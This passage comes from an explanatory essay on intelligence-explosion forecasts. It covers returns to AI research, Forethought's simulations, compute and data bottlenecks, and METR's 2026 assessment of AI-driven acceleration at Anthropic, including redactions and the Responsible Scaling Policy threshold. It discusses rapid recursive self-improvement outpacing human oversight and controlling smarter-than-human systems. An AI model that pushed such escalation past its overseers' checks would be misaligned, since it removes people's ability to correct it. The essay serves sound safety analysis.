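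Eth and Davidson then adjust the software estimates by judgement. Methods applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools around the model, multiply the gains from training and might double *r*. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Their best guess for recent years is therefore 1 to 4. But the number of chips grew fast in those years, and some of the apparent gains from research may have come from having more chips for experiments. With hardware held fixed, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, with the threshold in the middle.

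Chan and colleagues report newer estimates that Ho and Whitfill made in 2025. Across three subfields of AI research, the central values run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes a fizzle. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the different authors who had published in each subfield. That count misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and it treats every author alike. The resulting error could go in either direction.

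The available data also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute a trained model needs to run, while the estimates of *r* for AI research come from how much compute developers need to train a model to a given standard. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research effort has similar returns on both. Developers can also use more efficient training to make a smarter model instead of one that takes less compute to train, and then someone has to judge how many ordinary researchers the smarter model is equivalent to. Ord objects that the efficiency-only version describes a "labour explosion", in which the AIs become more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AGIs could always choose to work on intelligence too.

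### The same r can be fast or slow

Chan and colleagues use the Ho and Whitfill figures to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaging the three subfields gives *a* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

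An *a* of 1.40 is strange for a parameter meant as a penalty, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped one another far more than they got in one another's way. Other work on AI research assumes values between 0.5 and 0.75. With *a* at 0.6 and *r* unchanged, the tenfold increase would take about three years instead of 17 months.

The reason is that *r* only determines whether progress accelerates. How fast it accelerates depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, and that difference shrinks if both are small. Two forecasters could agree completely about *r* and still disagree about whether there would be time for several years of human-level research. (Both of these figures leave out the jump in pace when AIs first take over from human researchers, which would make the wait shorter.)

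### Three years of progress in one

The most detailed forecast is the August 2025 Forethought study by Davidson and Tom Houlden, which is also the source of the thirty-copies example. They hold computing power constant from the moment of full automation and ask how much progress software alone could bring. The answer depends mainly on three quantities: the initial speed-up, the value of *r*, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

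Davidson and Houlden assume that before the speed-up, software was doubling every three months, measured by how much research labour it can supply. Their median estimate is that research initially speeds up by a factor of 8, so the first doubling takes about 11 days.

Their estimate of *r* starts with Epoch's 1.4 for computer vision and goes through five adjustments:

- Cheaper training also allows more capable models, which they value at twice the gain in efficiency. This raises *r* to 2.8.
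- Improvements made after the main training run raise it to about 4.
- Without growth in the computing power available for experiments, it falls to about 3.
- Researchers can no longer pick easy ideas that work only on larger machines than anyone had before. This lowers it to 1.7.
- By 2030 software will be nearer its limits, and *r* drops to 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden's final estimate of *r* is close to their initial one only because large upward and downward corrections nearly cancel. They allow for a threefold error in either direction, which gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that *r* is above 1 at about 60%.

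In the median case, progress accelerates very slowly. Davidson and Houlden set *a* at 0.3, which combines a penalty of 0.6 for parallel work with the slowdown from a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. With *r* at 1.2, software has to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubles. If *r* is 2.5, a typical value among the cases above the threshold, the pace doubles after every five or six doublings of software.

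### How far software can improve

*r* cannot stay above 1 forever, because there is a limit to how little computing power expert-level thinking can run on. To estimate how much more efficient AI could become, Forethought compares AI training with human learning. By one estimate, a human brain does about 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. If training the first AI that can automate AI research takes 10^28, that AI needs 10,000 times as many calculations to learn as a person does. Allowing for error, Davidson and Houlden put the ratio between 100 and 1 million.

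Davidson and Houlden then consider how much better a learning system could be than a human brain. A network the size of the brain could use far more data than a person can take in over a lifetime, which might bring a 10-fold to 100,000-fold gain. Human AI researchers also spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to AI, and avoiding this could add another 3-fold to 10-fold. Better teaching material might add 3-fold to 300-fold. Other possible gains come from escaping the brain's physical constraints, finding better learning algorithms, and letting copies of an AI share their internal states instead of talking. Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure to 10, because some of the gains may overlap and 14 seemed extremely high to them.

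The two gaps add up to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. In the model, *r* falls steadily with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from there.

### What the simulation found

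Davidson and Houlden used a Monte Carlo simulation to combine their ranges. It picks a random value from each range, works out the resulting path of software progress, and repeats this many times. The probability of an outcome is the share of runs in which it happens. The simulation is as likely to pick an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 as one between 16 and 32.

In 57% of runs, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years did. At least three years of progress took place within four months in 41% of runs, and at least ten years in 12%. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace from hardware and software together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so software would have to advance six times as fast as it used to for three years of progress to take place in one.

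That requirement helps explain the main result. The chance of drawing an initial speed-up above six is about 60%, nearly the same as the model's 57%. The three-year result is therefore about what the model would give if the pace jumped on the first day and then stayed constant. Some runs accelerate and others slow down, and over a year these effects roughly cancel. The feedback loop matters more for the extreme outcomes. A constant speed-up would bring three years of progress in four months only about 21% of the time, half as often as in the full model, and could never bring ten.

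So someone who expects a long period of human-level research needs a reason to think that the initial jump would be small, and can't rely only on *r* being below 1. GPT-2 and ChatGPT were three years apart, as were ChatGPT's first model and OpenAI's o3. Davidson and Houlden expect that a similar advance, starting from AIs that match top human experts in AI research, would produce systems that are significantly superhuman in many fields.

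Six years of progress would be a million-fold increase in effective compute. By one estimate, which uses a conversion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, this could turn 30,000 expert-level AIs running at 30 times human speed into 30 million superintelligent AIs running at 120 times human speed.

Two variations of the model change the results only a little. In the first, developers use part of each software gain to shorten training runs, because weekly improvements are of little use if each new system takes three months to train. This barely changes the results. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year stays at about 60%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about a third. Davidson and Houlden attribute this rise to the higher values of *r* and the more distant limits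 that they use for an earlier starting point.

### Precise output from rough guesses

Much of what goes into a result like 57% is guesswork. One survey behind the initial speed-up had five respondents, whose answers ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold. The figures for learning beyond the human brain have even less support. Nothing in the study explains why better teaching material could be worth 300-fold but not 3,000-fold. Running the simulation more times would make the percentage more precise, but it wouldn't make any of these inputs more reliable.

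The assumed limit on software progress hardly affects whether three years of progress fit into one, because even the lowest value leaves room for six. It matters a great deal for fitting ten years into one, which is impossible in the 40% of runs where the limit is less than ten years of progress away. The most dramatic forecasts therefore depend on the least certain quantity. The 18% estimate is too low if the true limit is much further off than 16 orders of magnitude, and too high if returns collapse well before the limit.

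Davidson and Houlden admit most of this. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, and write that the exact numbers "are obviously not to be trusted". Still, because the model is explicit, critics can see which assumption they reject and enter their own values in the study's online tool. Davidson and Houlden conclude more broadly that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times, but would not be 30 times without a completely new approach to AI.

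They list other weaknesses too:

- Holding computing power constant is too cautious, because companies would go on buying chips.
- Assuming that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it used to may be too optimistic, because good training data could become expensive to produce.
- The smooth equations leave out both a superhuman AI's discovery of a radically better method and the possibility that current methods stop working soon after full automation. The real chances of very large and very small gains are therefore higher than the simulation shows.

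The study also assumes that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or assess the legal risk. It therefore estimates how fast AGIs could escalate if their developers wanted them to and let them.

### Software, chip designs and chip factories

AIs could also improve the hardware they run on. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AIs do the research of companies such as OpenAI. In the chip-technology loop, they do the research and design work of semiconductor firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip-production loop, AIs and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them.

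| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | about 50% | 12 to 13 |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and making the chips: many months | about 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | about 80% | 5, or 14 with all of the sun's energy |

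The slowest feedback loops are also the most likely to accelerate. Software research may run into diminishing returns, whereas hardware research has historically had much higher returns. Chip production needs almost no new ideas. If robots can build robots and factories, doubling their number doubles how many more they can build, and any improvement in their design pushes the returns above the threshold for acceleration.

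AIs would probably still automate software research before chip research and production. Software research takes place entirely on computers, and AI companies have all the data on how their own staff do it. In chip research, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and experiments need physical equipment. Automating chip production would also require advanced robots, and robotics has progressed fairly slowly.

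Some parts of each loop run much faster than the table suggests. Improvements made after the main training run can take days, and a factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks. But a few new chips make little difference to a company that already has a huge stock. Based on past growth in Nvidia's AI chip sales, Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take around a year.

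If the software loop is too weak to produce an intelligence explosion, the other two loops can still produce one later. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three loops. These are rough judgements that don't account for regulation, war and other human obstacles.

They describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, software and chip design together cannot sustain acceleration, so AI progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as robots build more factories. In the bumpy one, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude, then slows down, and the hardware loops take over after a long delay. In the rapid one, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AIs find ways to build chips much faster.

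The gradual scenario leaves the most time for human-level research, possibly years. The bumpy scenario also has a long pause, but it comes above human level. Davidson and colleagues equate three orders of magnitude with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so AIs that started level with human experts would probably be well beyond them by the time progress slowed. Alignment researchers would get extra years, but would spend them working with, and trying to control, systems already smarter than themselves.

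Even the rapid scenario takes months. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider such a takeoff very unlikely because computing power is limited and training a new model takes about three months. They think effective compute might eventually double every day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years, but only after the feedback loops have been accelerating for some time.

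## What could hold capability near the human level for a time?

The returns parameter *r* describes how quickly AI researchers run out of easy ideas, but other limits could also slow progress beyond human level. Testing an idea takes computing power, and training a new model takes months. Some subjects offer little data to learn from, and some tasks may still need a person. There may be a way around each of these limits.

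### Computing power for experiments

Suppose AIs replace a company's researchers and do 900 times as much thinking, with the same number of chips for experiments. How much this helps depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A clever team might design one good experiment instead of running ten poor ones. But it might still have to run all ten, because nobody can tell which idea works at full scale without trying it.

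Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In their usual formula, research effort *F* depends on compute *K* and labour *L*, with a weight γ on compute:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a shortage of either input limits how much more of the other can help. For example, if the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, raising labour 900-fold while compute stays fixed increases research effort about 240-fold when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, the same increase in labour roughly doubles research effort, and even infinite labour could not more than double it.

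In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude that if σ is above 1, the feedback loop accelerates under the usual condition, *r* > 1. If σ is below 1, software progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

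They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should have responded by using far more compute per employee, and the size of that response indicates σ. The estimate was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes.

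Whitfill and Wu's other version of the model accounts for the growing size of AI systems. If the best systems are ten times larger, a realistic test of a new idea may also have to be ten times larger. This version therefore replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking produces no extra progress unless the number of experiments also increases.

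The two versions give different results because they price the same compute purchases differently. One uses the price of a single calculation, which fell, so companies that spent a growing share of their budgets on compute seemed to be switching to a cheaper option. The other uses the price of an experiment near the frontier, which rose faster than wages because models grew so fast. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as buyers do when they cannot do without something.

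Neither estimate is very reliable. AI companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is sensitive to how they calculated compute prices. When they used another method, σ dropped to 0.89, just below the threshold.

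The main reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale were reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many. But that would be a one-off gain. To escape the bottleneck, AIs would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small ones. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, but they also give an example of how small runs can mislead. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute and fairly small ones with little.

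All the evidence on returns to research comes from years in which companies added staff and chips together. After full automation, research labour would surge while the stock of chips barely changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns under such unbalanced growth as future work.

Even a severe shortage of compute would not stop progress. With σ at 0.5 in the example above, research still goes twice as fast as it did with humans, so a step that would have taken them two years takes one. That might leave a comfortable period of human-level research, but the shortage would also limit alignment researchers who need to run experiments. Alignment work that consists mostly of thinking would benefit most.

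### Scarce data and tasks that need people

Language models acquired much of their knowledge from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of this text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts can write more training examples, but they would struggle to write useful ones for an AI that is already better than they are.

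Developers have got around both problems in mathematics and coding by having a model generate its own attempts, checking them with a program, and training the model on the ones that succeed. Much of AI research suits this method, since an agent can change training code and soon see whether it runs faster. In biology, feedback from the real world is slower, noisier and more expensive.

Ord thinks AI could in theory become more efficient without limit and still not surpass people in every area, because its performance may level off wherever there is no reliable way to score an answer. Existing training data also lack much knowledge that people never put into words.

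Scarce data would therefore do little to keep AIs at human level in the parts of AI research where results can be checked. It could do more to delay superintelligence, because an AI might far surpass any human at making training runs efficient while still only roughly matching human experts in fields where feedback takes years.

Tasks that resist automation are a more familiar worry. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) considers them in a model of several linked research sectors. Automating research in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity,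 meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years.

Bottlenecks do not overturn the result of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* as long as automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough. Under Amdahl's law, the total speed-up is capped at 5 times if people must do a fifth of the work, and at 100 times if they must do 1%. The paper assumes that every 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is also 1, each doubling of technology halves the human share and doubles the cap.

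No one knows how fast the human share would shrink in practice. Six years would leave plenty of time for human-level research, although AIs would pass human experts well before the model's singularity.

Tasks that only people can do would also slow progress mostly before AGI arrives, because an AGI can already do AI research. The main exception is physical work. People might still have to install chips and repair data centres, which would hold back hardware more than software.

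### Waiting for a model to train

Chan and colleagues regard training runs as the most significant slow process in AI research. A frontier run can take three months or more, and Epoch AI found that the length of these runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this growth to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A company that started later, with better chips and algorithms, could overtake a very long run before it finished.

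The limit that training time places on progress depends on how fast the field is moving. If automated research doubled software efficiency every few weeks, a nine-month training run would be badly out of date by the end. Developers would then have a reason to shorten training runs, even if each produced a smaller improvement.

Most mathematical models of the feedback loop treat progress as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately sped up the search for the next one. Ord objects that AI improves in steps, because a system has to exist before it can help build its successor. Each step is one pass around the feedback loop, and he calls the calendar time it takes the "generation time".

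Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its current value, so that ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. If a generation takes three months, ability reaches 1,806 after a year. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after three months.

Mathematicians call such a date a vertical asymptote, because the curve rises without limit as the date approaches. There can't be one if every generation takes the same amount of time, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, as it is in this sequence.

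To reach a vertical asymptote, generations have to get shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985. Computing speed at first doubles in two years. If AIs are doing the research, they now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and then three months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into four years. This requires the doubling times to shrink fast enough, not just approach zero. If they were 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and 6 months, dividing the original two years by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit. The first thousand doublings would take about 15 years, and only finitely many would be complete by any given date.

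Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total. The gains per generation can shrink, as long as their sum grows without limit. If generation times shrink too slowly to have a finite total, even much larger gains per generation cannot produce an asymptote.

Ord doubts that the time between AI generations could get anywhere near zero. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so improving them alone would soon stop helping. Better methods for the main training run take months. A replacement for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up while automation shortened the generations, continue as a very fast exponential once the generations could get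 no shorter, and level off much later.

We could rule out infinite growth and still know little about how long AI would stay near human level. Ord notes that making AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year. The length of the human-level period depends more on how long the first few generations of AI after AGI take than on whether the times between all generations sum to a finite number.

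### How delay limits amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats delay more broadly, as the time between an improvement in AI ability and the point when it makes later research more productive. This includes evaluating and deploying a new model as well as training it.

His model has a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for disease. It is the amount by which better AI raises research productivity, times the share of that gain that survives testing and deployment, divided by how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect fades.

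In this model, delay limits the speed of amplification but does not change whether the system is above or below the threshold. However much research the AIs do, the effect of an improvement can grow each cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number. If that number is 1.5, the effect can grow at most about fivefold in a year with a three-month cycle, or about 130-fold with a one-month cycle.

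These values are illustrative, and Burtsev presents his simulations as demonstrations, not forecasts. The model also lets companies borrow one another's improvements. If they borrow enough, the group can be above the threshold even though each company alone would be below it.

### Three months of work for 30,000 AIs

In Forethought's example, 30,000 AIs think at 30 times human speed. If their successor needed three months of training, each AI would experience 90 months, or 7.5 years, in that time. Together they would supply 30,000 × 7.5 = 225,000 researcher-years. The inputs are assumed, but the calculation shows how much research could fit into a wait that would seem short to outsiders.

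The 1,000 people they replaced would need 225 years to do as much raw work. Useful output would be lower. If it grew in proportion to the copies' speed but only with the square root of their number, three months would produce about 41 years of the old team's research. With Forethought's cautious median speed-up of 8, three months would produce two years of it.

If early AGIs have to wait months for a stronger model, some human-level research happens in the meantime, even if nobody wants it or orders a pause. The AIs may spend that time designing the generation after next.

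The wait could also be shorter or longer than one training run. A company might already have its next model half trained when its current one becomes good enough to replace its researchers. But the next model might be only slightly better, and getting far beyond human level would then take several training runs. Three runs would take nine months.

Training also competes with research for chips. At the ratio reported for OpenAI, training takes three quarters of the compute used for research and training. The AIs' thinking would need fairly little compute, so the shortage would be in compute for experiments. If the AIs supplied 900 times as much research labour as 1,000 people but had the same compute for experiments, each researcher-year would have only 1/900 as much. The AIs would have to rely on theory, small tests and closer study of old results.

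A developer in a hurry could give the training run all of these chips. If the run made full use of them, it would take about ten weeks instead of three months, but experiments would have to stop until it finished. Taking more chips from serving customers would shorten the run further but reduce revenue.

Better algorithms could save more time. If training became eight times as efficient, a three-month run could finish in about eleven days. But the resulting model would be no more capable than the one planned, because the whole efficiency gain would have been used to shorten the run.

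### Improving a model without the wait

Repeated post-training is probably the best way around the delay. A developer improves the existing model with more reinforcement learning, better tools or better ways of using extra computing time, instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues suggest this as a possible workaround, but say nobody knows how far it can go.

The answer depends on whether later rounds bring gains as large as the first. Suppose each round takes two weeks, so that six fit into about three months, and each makes the AIs 20% more productive at research. After six rounds, before the new model arrives, they are three times as productive as at the start. But if the first round brings a 20% gain and each later round brings half the gain of the one before, they are only about 45% more productive after six rounds.

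If the gains stayed steady, AIs would pass human level without a new training run, and the wait for a successor would do little to prolong the human-level period. If the gains shrank, AIs would get somewhat better but still be limited by what the original model could learn, so the wait would do more to prolong it.

Ord suggests that governments could collect data on this by requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. It would be just as useful to know how much each successive round of post-training improves the model, because that would show whether the gains were holding steady or running out.

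## How much are AI systems speeding up AI research in 2026?

AI companies rarely let outsiders see how fast their research is going. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, allowed this for Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration came from AI.

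### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

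METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

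The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Some of the METR staff who worked on the project disagreed with the central estimate.

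The index also covers only well-specified tasks, mostly ones whose answers a program can check. Progress on vaguer work, such as deciding what to research, may have sped up less. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like acceleration. METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

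### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's guess is about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but other causes are harder to rule out. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, describes METR's reasoning that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but doesn't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks such factors probably mattered in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

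The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of that. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Anthropic's employees report much bigger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

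People also still direct the research. METR found that AI mostly assists and cannot yet make highly significant contributions fully on its own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades the company's research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction, under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and no area had reached AL5.

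About 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Unlike the 30,000 AIs in Forethought's example, these agents still need people. The company's progress is now roughly twice as fast, while Forethought's cautious median estimate is that full automation would make progress 8 times as fast.

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028 that could advance both deep learning and alignment. That goal doesn't show how much AI has already sped up OpenAI's research, and METR's assessment covers only Anthropic.

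### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's report, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

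Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80% share, or METR's finding that it saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, compute or data that would block further progress over the next 12 months. If METR is right, the obstacles that could keep AI near human level will not stop Anthropic's progress in that period. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment as it got more detailed information, and it is not confident in its final view.

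thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. It may, but METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Publishing everything might start a better argument without settling it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious reason, but the redactions also suit Anthropic because it competes with those others.

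Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on it, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic reports that safety work received about 6% of its AI research compute during one week in July, and about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research. It calls both figures conservative. The split was one of the most useful things METR could have verified for anyone hoping that fast AI research will go into alignment.

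### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Whether progress is "almost twice as fast" or "twice as fast" matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The July 2026 version defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches it when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

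In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

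METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

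In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its policy.

An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A rule that takes effect at exactly 2 therefore depends heavily on the judgement of whoever applies it, in this case the company whose work it would burden.

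### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Research can double in speed and then stop accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors worked out what continued acceleration would require. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep it going without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute.

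They express the strength of each link in the feedback loop as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect later progress both directly and by making AI more capable, so the condition is

E₁ + (E₂ × E₃) > 1

E₁ is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new improvements. E₂ is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, and E₃ is the effect of AI capability on the rate of improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that E₁ is 0.4 because ideas are getting harder to find, E₂ is 0.5 and E₃ is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so the acceleration dies out. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and E₃ rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself. (In the growth model from earlier, E₁ is 1 − *b*, and after full automation the product is *a*, which gives the familiar condition that *a* must exceed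 *b*.)

Cunningham and his co-authors then applied this condition to real data and found that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that AI engineers report, they estimated that the actual increase had been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, research productivity doubles with every eight points of capability, rather than every five as it would at 15%. They therefore judged that the loop was not yet strong enough to meet the condition, but saw ample evidence that it was getting stronger.

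METR's later findings make a self-sustaining loop more plausible but don't show that one exists. METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic's training compute was still growing during the period METR studied, so we don't know whether the acceleration would continue if compute stopped growing.

In principle, the staff polls could help estimate the return, though METR has given good reasons not to treat them as a measurement. Reported productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the latest internal model. Taken at face value, this would put the return above the 15% threshold if the newer model scores less than five points higher, and below even the earlier estimate of 9% if it scores more than eight points higher.

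*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimising an AI research benchmark, from the broad ones that most other work needs. The self-improvement loop could speed up narrow capabilities without improving broad ones much. METR's main figure comes from well-specified tasks, so it is better evidence about narrow acceleration than about the broad acceleration that would lead to superintelligence.

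### From a twofold speed-up to superintelligence in a year

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from METR's report that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

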